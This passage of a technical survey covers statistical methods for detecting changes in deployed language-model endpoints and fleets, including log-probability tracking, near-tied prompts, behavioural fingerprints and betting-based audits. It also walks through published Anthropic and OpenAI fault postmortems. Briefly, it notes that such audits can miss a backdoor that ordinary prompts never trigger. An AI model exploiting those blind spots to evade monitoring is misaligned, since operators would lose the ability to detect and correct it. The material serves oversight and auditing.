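The cheapest signal uses the model's own probabilities. To produce a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the largest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token of output and record the 5 to 20 log-probabilities that come back. The values fluctuate even between identical requests, because they depend slightly on the other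 requests in the same batch and on the hardware. The method therefore repeats the request and compares averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in an earlier and a later sample, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right| ,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test then pools the two samples and reshuffles them many times. The p-value is the share of reshuffles that give an $S$ at least as large as the observed one.

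Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models, with ten requests on each side of the comparison. A changed model had a higher $S$ than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time (this percentage is the AUC, and guessing would give 50%). Using repeated runs of a 100-question algebra test instead gave an AUC of 87.8% and cost more than 2,000 times as much. Sending one request an hour for this method costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but struggled with low-rank fine-tuning, which alters the weights far less.

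They also tracked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false positives, they flagged a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. An $S$ of 1.0 means the probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the live search was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Two providers declined to give details and two did not reply.

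Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter return log-probabilities. This doesn't limit an operator who runs the models, but an outside auditor often has to work from the text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that detects changes from text alone, using prompts for which the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

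Two-token arithmetic shows why a near tie is so sensitive. Let $g$ be the gap between the two highest scores (logits) and $\tau$ the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The model picks the leading token with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g/\tau})$. If a change in the model moves the gap by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then $p$ moves by about $\varepsilon\, p(1-p)/\tau$. A single draw has variance $p(1-p)$, so the squared ratio of signal to noise is

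$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\, p(1-p)}{\tau^2} .$$

As the temperature $\tau$ falls, the ratio grows without limit for an exact tie, because $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter. If there is a gap $g$ instead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks like $e^{-g/\tau}$ and the ratio goes to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, a tied prompt is about 5,500 times as informative as one with a gap of 1.

Rounding and fluctuations between requests produce many exact ties, which would otherwise almost never occur. To find them, B3IT sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. With 2,000 prompts per endpoint, it found at least one usable prompt on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then uses the first 50 answers to each kept prompt as the reference.

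A routine check sends five such prompts three times each. In the laboratory, this check reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year when run hourly, while the best earlier text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88. The check's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

A simple version of the test raises an alarm if one sample contains a token that the other lacks. But three draws from an unchanged tie all give the same token a quarter of the time, so this version would give a false positive in a quarter of three-draw checks on each prompt. Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured how far the frequencies differed and averaged over the prompts. On live services they also required the difference to persist for at least four days. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight changes. The provider's public changelog confirms one of them, in which requests for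 one Mistral model had started to reach a larger one.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, also look only at the first token but query the model far more often. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts to build one "fingerprint". It converts each first token into a vector and, for each prompt, measures the distance between the new set of vectors and a baseline set. A permutation test on the total distance gives a p-value, and the system accumulates evidence from successive p-values until it declares a change.

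In controlled tests, the next hourly fingerprint was enough to detect a change of model family, version, serving software or numerical precision. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. There were no false positives, but only a few tests were run. On the live service of the provider DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint of one model in November 2025 triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by the model's developer showed none.

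Fixed prompts are easier to reuse than near-tied prompts, which the operator may have to find again after every change. But 800 requests is more than 50 times the number B3IT requires, and no published test compares the two methods directly.

### Signals from scored behaviour

First tokens reveal that something is different, but not whether answers have become more toxic or less accurate. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score the behaviour itself. They send each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on earlier answers, learns which scores are typical of which model. The test then places a bet on the next pair of scores, $b$ from the original and $b'$ from the current model:

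$$L = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The bettor's wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by $L$ after each pair. An alarm is triggered if it reaches 20. The operator tolerates a difference in behaviour of up to $\varepsilon$. While the true difference is at most $\varepsilon$, the average of the numerator is at most $1+\varepsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\varepsilon$, so no betting strategy increases wealth on average. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%.

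Richter and colleagues removed the safety training of three open models by fine-tuning and saved ten altered versions of each. For the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, their test detected the change in toxicity within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. More strongly altered versions needed fewer prompts. The false positive rate stayed below 5% in runs of up to 4,000 prompts. On a translation task, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model after about 100 prompts. Richter and colleagues did not test any live service.

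The tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes the test more useful to an operator than a search for any difference. In one toxicity test, Richter and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the difference caused by changing only the sampling settings. But the test can miss rare behaviour, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger. It also needs a scoring function that works, and designing one is still an open problem for some behaviours, such as deception.

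The four signals compare as follows:

| Signal | Smallest change detected | False positives | Requests per check | Found on live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | One fine-tuning step | Unknown on live services | 10 in tests, 1 an hour live | 37 suspected changes, 189 endpoints |
| Near-tied prompts | One fine-tuning step (AUC 0.87) | 25% per prompt for the simplest test, lower after averaging | 15 | 8 changes, 53 endpoints |
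| Fingerprints | Temperature 0.7 to 0.6 | None in a few controlled tests | 800 | Almost constant change at one provider, none at another |
| Scored behaviour | Mildest loss of safety training, in almost 80% of runs | Below 5% over a whole run | 100 to 2,000 prompts, each sent to two models | Not tested |

### From a signal to a local statistic

Log-probability tracking and B3IT compare two fixed samples, one from before a possible change and one from after. Two recent audits of gateways that resell access to models do the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a set number of outputs, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) combines the p-values of several probes into one. These tests are designed for a single comparison. Repeating them every hour causes the same false alarms as the hourly significance test, and their statistics cannot be used in a CUSUM without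 modification.

The statistic $S$ is a sum of absolute differences, so it is never negative, and a running total of it would climb even if nothing changed. The live version compares two adjacent windows of 24 hourly readings. After a lasting change, the difference peaks at 24 hours and disappears at 48, when both windows contain only changed readings. Successive values of $S$ also share most of their data. A CUSUM needs readings that don't share data and that stay different for as long as the change lasts, so each one has to be compared with a fixed baseline. Chauvin and colleagues mention the CUSUM as a possible improvement to log-probability tracking but did not try it.

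To standardize log-probabilities, the operator records the log-probability of one common token every hour during normal running, then computes the mean and standard deviation. Suppose these are −0.70 and 0.04. A new reading of −0.64 becomes $(-0.64 + 0.70)/0.04 = 1.5$, and a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 adds $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. The value could move in either direction, so the two-sided Lorden-Pollak detector is the natural choice. Errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation affect every standardized reading.

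If the operator prefers a distance such as $S$, the baseline distances must come from samples of the same size as those used in monitoring. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows why in a simulation of 17 AI agents. A common shortcut, splitting the baseline data in half and measuring the distance between the halves, wrongly flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest risk tier. The false flags disappeared when the calibration copied the comparison made in production.

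Near-tied prompts give a betting factor directly. Take a prompt on which an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time, and suppose that after a change it picks one of them 95% of the time, without anyone knowing which. The likelihood ratio for each draw is then 1.9 for the favoured token and 0.1 for the other. Averaging over the two possible favourites gives, for three draws,

$$L = \begin{cases} \tfrac12(1.9^3 + 0.1^3) = 3.43 & \text{if all three agree} \\ \tfrac12(1.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.1^2 \times 1.9) = 0.19 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

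On an unchanged prompt, all three draws match a quarter of the time, and the average is $0.25 \times 3.43 + 0.75 \times 0.19 = 1$, as an e-detector requires. The logarithm of $L$ falls by 0.94 per check on average before the change and rises by 0.82 after it. Three matching draws ruin the simple test but do little harm here, because they count as weak evidence and most of the following checks cancel it.

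If a test produces only p-values, each p-value $p$ must be converted into a factor that multiplies the evidence, such as $L = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. This factor averages exactly 1 if $p$ is uniform in normal running. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The p-value must never be zero, so a permutation test has to count the observed arrangement as one of the reshuffles. Each p-value must also be valid given all the earlier ones. This fails if every comparison reuses the same small baseline, because an unlucky baseline makes all later p-values too low. Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same one until it declares a change, so it could have this problem, although its controlled tests showed no false positives.

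Richter and colleagues' factor has the right form, but their wealth process does not suit long-term monitoring. It tests for a difference present from the start, so the wealth can fall during months of normal running and must then recover before the test can detect a later change. Using the same factor in the e-detector recursion $M_t = (M_{t-1}+1)L_t$ removes this problem. The neural network would probably also need to learn only from recent answers, since months of normal answers would dilute the few changed ones.

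Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, build an e-detector for a single stream of text or images, with no second model running alongside. Before each new item $X_t$ arrives, the method chooses a function $f_t$ that it expects to be larger after a change. It then compares the item with a stored set of $m$ normal items $Z_1, \ldots, Z_m$:

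$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\left(1 + \lambda\left[f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i)\right]\right).$$

The function can come from a classifier or from a language model that proposes yes/no questions, and it can change at every step as long as it never depends on the stored set. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience rose from 52% to 88%. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and "Does the review mention ambience?" as $f$, a "yes" multiplies the evidence by 1.24 and a "no" by 0.74. After the change, the log of the evidence grows by about 0.15 per review on average, roughly half as fast as with the exact likelihood ratio. The method found almost the same question by itself.

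Zhou and colleagues prove that the ARL guarantee holds as $m$ grows, and they find that 30 stored items were enough in their experiments. Storing only 30 looks risky for an individual fleet. If the 30 stored reviews happened to mention ambience 43% of the time, one standard error away from the true rate, the statistic for this fixed question would drift upward on unchanged reviews, and this drift would again not show up in an ARL averaged over many baselines.

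### Strong signals and weak ones

Whether a combining rule is worth having depends on how much evidence each check provides. If the readings are normal, an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to a shift of 1.6 standard deviations, or 1.27 units of KL information. A CUSUM run on B3IT readings would therefore gain more than one unit of evidence per check after a single step of fine-tuning. If a larger change made each of the five near-tied prompts always produce a single token, the CUSUM would gain about 4.1 units per check, assuming independent draws. It would then cross the MAX threshold of 11.27 in three checks, so shrinking and adding the evidence from other instances could make detection very little faster.

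Behaviour scores give much weaker evidence. If the betting test takes 500 prompts to reach a wealth of 20, it gains $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ units in all, or 0.006 per prompt. To gain half a unit an hour, as in the running example, the operator would have to score 83 prompts an hour on each instance. Adding up evidence from several instances could help here.

Evidence also weakens if only some of the measured requests reach a changed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that save money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model. One faulty machine in a server pool has the same effect. If one request in ten goes to the changed model, the average score shifts by a tenth as much, and the KL information, which scales with the square of the shift, falls to about a hundredth. An operator who can address each server should therefore monitor servers individually. An outside auditor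 usually can't, because the provider decides which server answers.

### Weights, behaviour and users

A signal can change for at least three reasons: the weights or serving software changed, the model behaves in a way that affects users, or users are asking different questions. Signals differ in how they respond to each of these causes.

Fixed prompts remove most of the users' influence, though heavy traffic can still alter the numerical results by changing how requests are batched. Measurements on fixed prompts therefore mostly detect technical changes, many of which are harmless. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the tokeniser. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a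 machine failed. Neither change necessarily made the answers worse. A provider could also make answers shorter without affecting the first token, and a test that checks only that token would miss the change.

Such changes are common enough to overwhelm a fleet monitor. The 37 suspected changes came from 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 a year for each endpoint. In the B3IT data the rate is about 2.4 a year, though for a much smaller set of cheaper endpoints. Even at the lower rate, 100 endpoints would produce a change about every four days. The threshold in the running example allows one false alarm in seven months, but the operator would have to answer true alarms about unimportant changes far more often. Operators know about most changes to their own systems and can start a new baseline after each planned one, which leaves the unplanned changes, the ones worth an alarm.

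When a model is replaced, the new baseline has to come from the new model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulates replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller one in a system designed to miss at most 10% of correct answers. The miss rate averaged 9.9% with fresh data from the new model but rose to 16.4% with the old model's scores.

Scores from real traffic are closer to what users experience, but they depend on the users' behaviour as well as the model's. Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using the drafts and the doctors' edits from 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive detectors caught the change faster than the fixed ones. The questions the language model proposed also showed that doctors restructured the notes and cut redundant text less often after the update.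 Zhou and colleagues point out that if the cause were unknown, fewer edits could equally mean that the doctors had stopped checking carefully.

Running the original model on the same prompts, as Richter and colleagues do, separates a change in the model from a change in what users ask. If both models are identical, their scores have the same distribution on every prompt, so the average of $L$ stays at 1 whatever the users ask. A tolerance above zero weakens this protection, because a difference within the limit on the old mix of questions may exceed it on the new one. The method also requires a second answer to every scored prompt. An operator could generate fewer of these by using one reference copy for the whole fleet, but then chance errors in its answers would affect every instance at once.

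First-token probes take little compute and seem most useful to an operator for checking that every instance is running the intended software, while scored behaviour seems most useful as evidence that something has gone wrong for users.

### Spending a limited number of probes

First-token checks use so little compute that an operator can run them on every instance. Scoring behaviour on 100 instances with 83 prompts per instance each hour requires 8,300 answers an hour, or 16,600 if a reference model also answers each prompt. If that is too much, the operator has to decide each hour which instances to probe.

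Suppose the budget allows probes of ten of the 100 instances each hour, and each probe gives one reading of the kind in the running example. A fixed rotation then reads each instance once every ten hours. Taking a tenth as many readings gives fewer chances of a false alarm, so the MAX threshold can fall by about $\log 10$. A single changed instance still needs around 19 readings to reach the lower threshold, which takes almost eight days.

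Adaptive sampling sends more probes to the streams that show evidence of a change. Halme and Koivunen describe the simplest version, which probes one stream until its CUSUM raises an alarm or returns to zero, and in the second case moves on to the next stream. For a change in a single stream, this is asymptotically as good as observing every stream, because the time it takes to find the changed stream does not grow with $\gamma$. The search can still take a long time. The CUSUM of a normal instance, tuned to a shift of 1, is at zero just over half the time, so an average visit lasts about 1.9 readings. With one probe an hour, a round of 100 normal instances takes about eight days.

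With ten probes an hour, a round takes about 19 hours. A changed instance waits half a round on average for its first visit. Its statistic then has a 53% chance of climbing without returning to zero; otherwise the instance has to wait for another round. By a rough calculation, the visit that leads to an alarm begins 27 hours after the change, and the alarm comes about 46 hours after the change. This is roughly a quarter of the delay with a fixed rotation, and twice the 23 hours the MAX rule takes when it has data from every instance.

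The best-known method for several probes at a time is top-r adaptive sampling, or TRAS, from 2015. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) uses it as the baseline for comparison. TRAS updates a probed stream in the usual way and adds a small bonus $\Delta$ to the statistic of every other stream:

$$W_{k,t} = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; W_{k,t-1} + \ell(X_{k,t})\big) & \text{if stream } k \text{ was probed} \\ W_{k,t-1} + \Delta & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

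The method then probes the $q$ streams with the largest statistics at the next step. The bonus ensures that every stream is eventually probed. Halme and Koivunen explain that without the bonus, the method can spend a long time on a single stream that looks suspicious by chance.

TRAS raises an alarm when the sum of the $r$ largest statistics passes a threshold, which is order thresholding. This suits limited probing because the streams with the largest statistics are the ones that get the probes, so if $r$ is no larger than $q$, the sum consists mostly of real measurements. A plain sum would also include the bonuses added every hour for the 90 unprobed instances, which aren't based on measurements. Soft thresholding should also work, as long as an instance gets a probe before its bonuses alone lift its statistic past the censoring level.

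The 2020 paper reports that the delay is sensitive to $\Delta$ and that nobody knows how best to choose it. In the running example, $\Delta$ has an upper limit of about 0.056. When all the statistics are well above zero, the ten probed normal instances lose 0.5 each per hour and the 90 unprobed ones gain $\Delta$ each. If $90\Delta$ exceeds 5, the statistics of a normal fleet grow until they cause a false alarm. A value of 0.01 is safely below this limit and still keeps the rotation going.

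Later methods also aim to infer something about the unprobed streams. *Partially-Observable Sequential Change-Point Detection for Autocorrelated Data via Upper Confidence Region* (2024) lists competing methods, including one that uses the correlations between streams and another that uses their positions in space. In a fleet, instances on the same hardware or software version might serve as neighbours, but nobody seems to have tried this.

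Another way to reduce measurement is to vary the quality of the probe. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) gives a CUSUM that switches between a lower-quality and a higher-quality measurement and adds the evidence from both to one statistic. An operator could score a handful of prompts on each instance every hour, and a few hundred on any instance that starts to look suspicious. Both measurements should measure the same behaviour, because otherwise a harmless software change could use up the higher-quality probes.

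### Use on fleets of models

Searches of arXiv up to December 2026 found no paper that applies SUM-shrinkage, or a similar global rule, to a fleet of deployed language models. Companies may use such a rule internally or may have described one elsewhere. The published work on SUM-shrinkage, such as that of Yang and colleagues, concerns sensors and simulated streams.

The closest studies monitor several models at once but do not add up weak evidence from separate detectors. Chauvin and colleagues judge each endpoint separately, as does Stability Monitor when it declares a change. Leshin and colleagues compare each provider of a model with the pooled answers of all the others, which shows which providers stand out but does not produce a global alarm. Narayanan and Nagaraj flag their 17 simulated agents one by one. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* comes closer, using a language model's scores from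 eight nodes and giving a guarantee that holds at any stopping time. It raised an alarm within 5,000 queries on every simulated stream with a harmful shift and on none without a shift, but it was tested on only eight nodes, and the streams replayed stored scores.

The assumption of a fixed baseline may fail for some deployments. Xie cites *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) on agents that learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. The distribution of their normal behaviour changes over time, so every local detector described here would eventually signal a change.

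The hourly log-probabilities from 189 endpoints are the closest we have to real data for trying the rule. But those endpoints serve many models from ten companies, and no provider has confirmed any of the suspected changes. A convincing test would need many copies of one model, a weak behavioural signal from each, and a change that experimenters make to a few copies at a known time.

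## Whether a shift stays confined to a few instances

Shrinking the local statistics helps only if most instances stay normal while a few change. No published experiment tests this on a fleet of models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described faults in their services in enough detail to show where the changes occurred.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers the models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms as well as its own. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

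The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

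The second fault came from a wrong setting on TPU servers. From 25 August, some models occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug on TPUs that could make a model drop its most probable next token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

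The account suggests that only the routing error was confined to a few servers, and it harmed only some of the requests there. The wrong setting was on a whole class of hardware but spoiled few answers. The compiler bug affected some requests and not others.

### Why the evaluations did not catch them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says this process failed for several reasons. The evaluations were noisy. They also missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the problems users reported looked like random variation.

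A benchmark could reveal little when only some questions go to the wrong servers. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, which gives the score a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions, or four, go to the wrong servers, failing all four lowers the score by less than half a standard error. If 16%, or 80 questions, go to the wrong servers and one in ten of the correct answers among them becomes wrong, the score falls by 1.3 points, still less than one standard error.

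That assumes the benchmark requests pass through the same routing as users' requests. A test that goes directly to a correctly configured server misses the fault. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gives the load-balancing error as an example of what these evaluations should catch.

### How dilution slows detection

The share of 0.8% can mean two very different things for a monitor. In the first case, 8 of 1,000 streams shift by one standard deviation and the rest stay normal. The average over the fleet has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$ and shifts by 0.008, or about 0.25 of its own standard deviation. Its KL information is therefore 0.032 per reading, and the first-order limit on the delay for an ARL of 5,000 is

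$$\frac{\log 5000}{0.032} \approx 266 \text{ readings}.$$

A rule designed for exactly those eight streams would receive $8 \times 0.5 = 4$ units per reading, so its limit is about 2 readings. Real rules fall between the two. The middle four rows of the table are rough calculations from the approximations and simulations in earlier sections:

| Rule, with 8 of 1,000 streams changed | Delay in readings |
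|---|---|
| Fleet average, first-order limit | 266 |
| Fleet average, CUSUM tuned to the shift | about 130 |
| Plain sum of CUSUMs | about 25 |
| MAX | about 16 |
| Soft thresholding, b = log 100 | about 13 |
| The eight streams known, first-order limit | 2 |

In the second case, the same number of bad requests is spread evenly, so that 0.8% of the requests on every instance go wrong. Each stream's average then shifts by only 0.008, and the 1,000 streams together supply

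$$1000 \times \frac{0.008^2}{2} = 0.032$$

units per reading. This equals the information in the fleet average, so no combining rule can beat the first-order limit of 266 readings, and averaging the fleet is the right thing to do. Concentrating the fault in eight streams supplies 125 times as much evidence. The way an operator divides requests into streams can therefore matter much more than the choice of combining rule.

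For a single instance, suppose only a share $\varepsilon$ of its requests go wrong, and that the full fault would shift its score by 1. The average then shifts by $\varepsilon$ and the limit on the delay becomes

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\varepsilon^2/2} \approx \frac{17}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With hourly scores, this is 665 hours at 16% and about 30 years at 0.8%. The second figure has no practical meaning, because a rule with an ARL of 5,000 hours raises an alarm by chance long before then. The approximation used earlier for a mistuned CUSUM gives actual delays of about 250 hours at 16% and 3,500 hours at 0.8%. So the delay grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ only while it is well below the ARL. Beyond that point, the rule raises an alarm hardly sooner than it would with no shift.

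Scoring more requests can compensate, but the number needed also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. To get as much evidence as an undiluted fault would give, an operator would have to score about 39 times as many requests when the share $\varepsilon$ is 16%, and more than 15,000 times as many when it is 0.8%.

The square comes from measuring an average. If the operator instead counts errors that almost never occur in normal running, the evidence dilutes more slowly. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 answers an hour for stray foreign characters, which normally appear in one answer in a million. If a fault raises this to one in a thousand, the count supplies about 5.9 units of KL information an hour. If the fault affects only a tenth as many requests, the count still supplies about 0.37, or a sixteenth as much, whereas the evidence from an average would fall to a hundredth. After the second fault,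 Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Counting errors this way finds only the kinds that someone anticipated.

### Choosing what counts as a stream

Treating each server or pool of servers as one stream, the natural choice in a fleet, can hide a fault, as the routing error shows. The long-context servers gave degraded answers to short requests but presumably still handled the long requests they were meant for. A score averaged over all requests on one of those servers would mix the two kinds.

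Fixed prompts sent directly to each server might reveal nothing. On 5 August the servers began to receive the wrong requests, but the servers themselves did not change. A short test prompt would probably have scored just as badly in July, so the poor score would have been part of the baseline. With a separate stream for each combination of server type and request length, a simple count would have revealed short requests arriving where there should have been almost none. This is an inference from Anthropic's account, in which the company does not say what it logged at the time.

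Suppose an operator scores the same number of requests an hour on each of 100 servers, a tenth of the requests are short, and a fault affects only the short requests on one server. Averaging all of that server's requests reduces the shift tenfold. Averaging only the short ones keeps the full shift but adds noise, because there are fewer of them. Overall, splitting the stream this way gives ten times as much evidence of the fault.

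If the stream for the affected request type supplies 0.5 units an hour, the mixed stream supplies 0.05. Splitting the streams by ten request types produces 1,000 streams instead of 100, so the MAX rule needs a higher threshold. It still detects the fault in about 28 hours, compared with about 180 hours for the mixed streams.

Splitting too finely slows detection when a fault affects everything on a server. If the server's combined stream supplies 0.5 units an hour, the MAX rule detects the fault in about 23 hours. After a split into ten equal request types, each stream supplies 0.05 units an hour and would need about 230 hours to reach the threshold. An operator can run both sets of streams and allot half of the permitted false alarms to each set. This raises each threshold by about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which delays detection by less than an hour and a half at 0.5 units an hour, far less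 than the delay from choosing the wrong set.

OpenAI took a similar approach when users complained about its coding agent, Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how the team linked user feedback to the cluster and hardware that served each request, and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. The team removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. A separate bug, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large cause for the complaints.

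Comparing machines with one another was important here because a change detector with a separate baseline for each machine would not have flagged the older hardware if it had always been slightly worse.

### Faults in the product instead of the servers

No way of dividing the servers would have isolated the Claude Code faults of March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, so fixed prompts sent to the API would not have detected the faults.

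On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface appear frozen. Most users kept the new default. On 26 March, a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour began clearing it on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt coding quality.

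Each change affected a different part of traffic on its own schedule, and the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions that Anthropic's staff tested.

The table sets these faults beside the earlier ones and adds the division of traffic that would probably have isolated each:

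| Fault | Dates | Where it appeared | Useful division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms | Short requests on long-context servers | Server type and request length |
| Stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | TPU servers of Anthropic's own API | Hardware |
| Dropped tokens | late August to 12 September 2025 | Some batch sizes and configurations on TPUs | Hardware, model and batch size |
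| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions on the default setting | Product setting |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for an hour | Session history |
| Length limits | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions on three models | Product version |

Whether some of these changes are sparse or dense depends on how the fleet is divided. An operator monitoring individual servers would probably have found the Claude Code faults spread thinly over all of them, in which case shrinking doesn't help. Grouping by product settings instead would have shown a large change in one group. The lower reasoning effort affected most Claude Code users, so within that product the change was dense however the servers were divided.

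The choice of evaluation also mattered. Anthropic tested the length limits for several weeks and found no regression. When it later removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Suppose that means a fall from 80% to 77%, and that an operator scores 100 answers an hour on the same evaluation. The hourly average then shifts by 0.75 of its standard deviation, and a CUSUM would need about 22 hours to detect it. Running 20 such evaluations side by side would add about 11 hours, and might be necessary because nobody knows which one will show the problem. Either delay is well within the four days that the instruction was live, so the hard part was having the right evaluation, which a better combining rule would not have replaced.

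Session logs might have supplied another measurement. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files with about 235,000 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Her analysis was retrospective, and Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in it, but an operator could compute the ratio of reading to editing for every session as it happens.

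Some faults affect nearly every model at once. According to Anthropic's status page entry *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed at the worst point of an incident on 16 June 2026. Anthropic posted the first notice six minutes after the incident began. Failed requests are much easier to detect than worse answers, so this is weak evidence of how quickly a behavioural shift would be noticed.

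These published cases are skewed towards faults that many users noticed, because those are the faults companies investigate. A slight change on a handful of servers might never produce enough complaints to prompt an investigation. The cases still show that an operator cannot count on a fixed number of changed streams, even after choosing the streams well.

### Several censoring levels at once

Simulations by Liu and colleagues showed that the best censoring level depends on how many streams change. One remedy is to run SUM-shrinkage at several levels in parallel and raise an alarm when any version passes its own threshold. All versions use the same local statistics, so the extra computation is trivial.

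Each version adds its own false alarms, so the operator has to divide the budget. If version $j$ has an ARL of $\gamma_j$, the ARL of the whole set is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1/\gamma_1 + 1/\gamma_2 + \cdots + 1/\gamma_J}.$$

Three versions with an ARL of 15,000 hours each therefore have a combined ARL of 5,000 hours. Pollak (2021), in *A Rule of Thumb*, proves this formula for large ARLs when the detectors watch separate streams that are not too strongly dependent. Versions that apply different censoring levels to the same CUSUMs are much more strongly dependent. Their false alarms will often coincide, so the formula underestimates their combined ARL. In one of Pollak's simulations, two detectors with ARLs of about 1,700 readings each watched streams with a correlation of 0.8. The first false alarm came after about 1,007 readings on average, while the formula gives 850.

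The shares need not be equal. As with the weights on possible sets of streams, a CUSUM that gets a share $p$ of the budget needs a threshold higher by $\log(1/p)$, which is 0.69 for a half and 2.3 for a tenth. An operator who thinks dense changes are unlikely can give them a small share and lose little speed on sparse ones. The thresholds for shrunken sums rise by somewhat more, because the total has a longer tail than a single CUSUM. Their exact values should come from simulation.

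For 100 streams, a sensible pair would be soft thresholding at $\log 100$ and the plain sum, with half the budget each. By a rough calculation from the simulated delays, this adds less than two readings to the delay when one stream changes and about a third of a reading when five do. When 50 streams change, the plain sum raises the alarm first, and the delay falls from 5.2 readings to about 3. The pair helps more in a noisier setting or a larger fleet, where the wrong censoring level adds more delay.

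### The adaptive top-r rule

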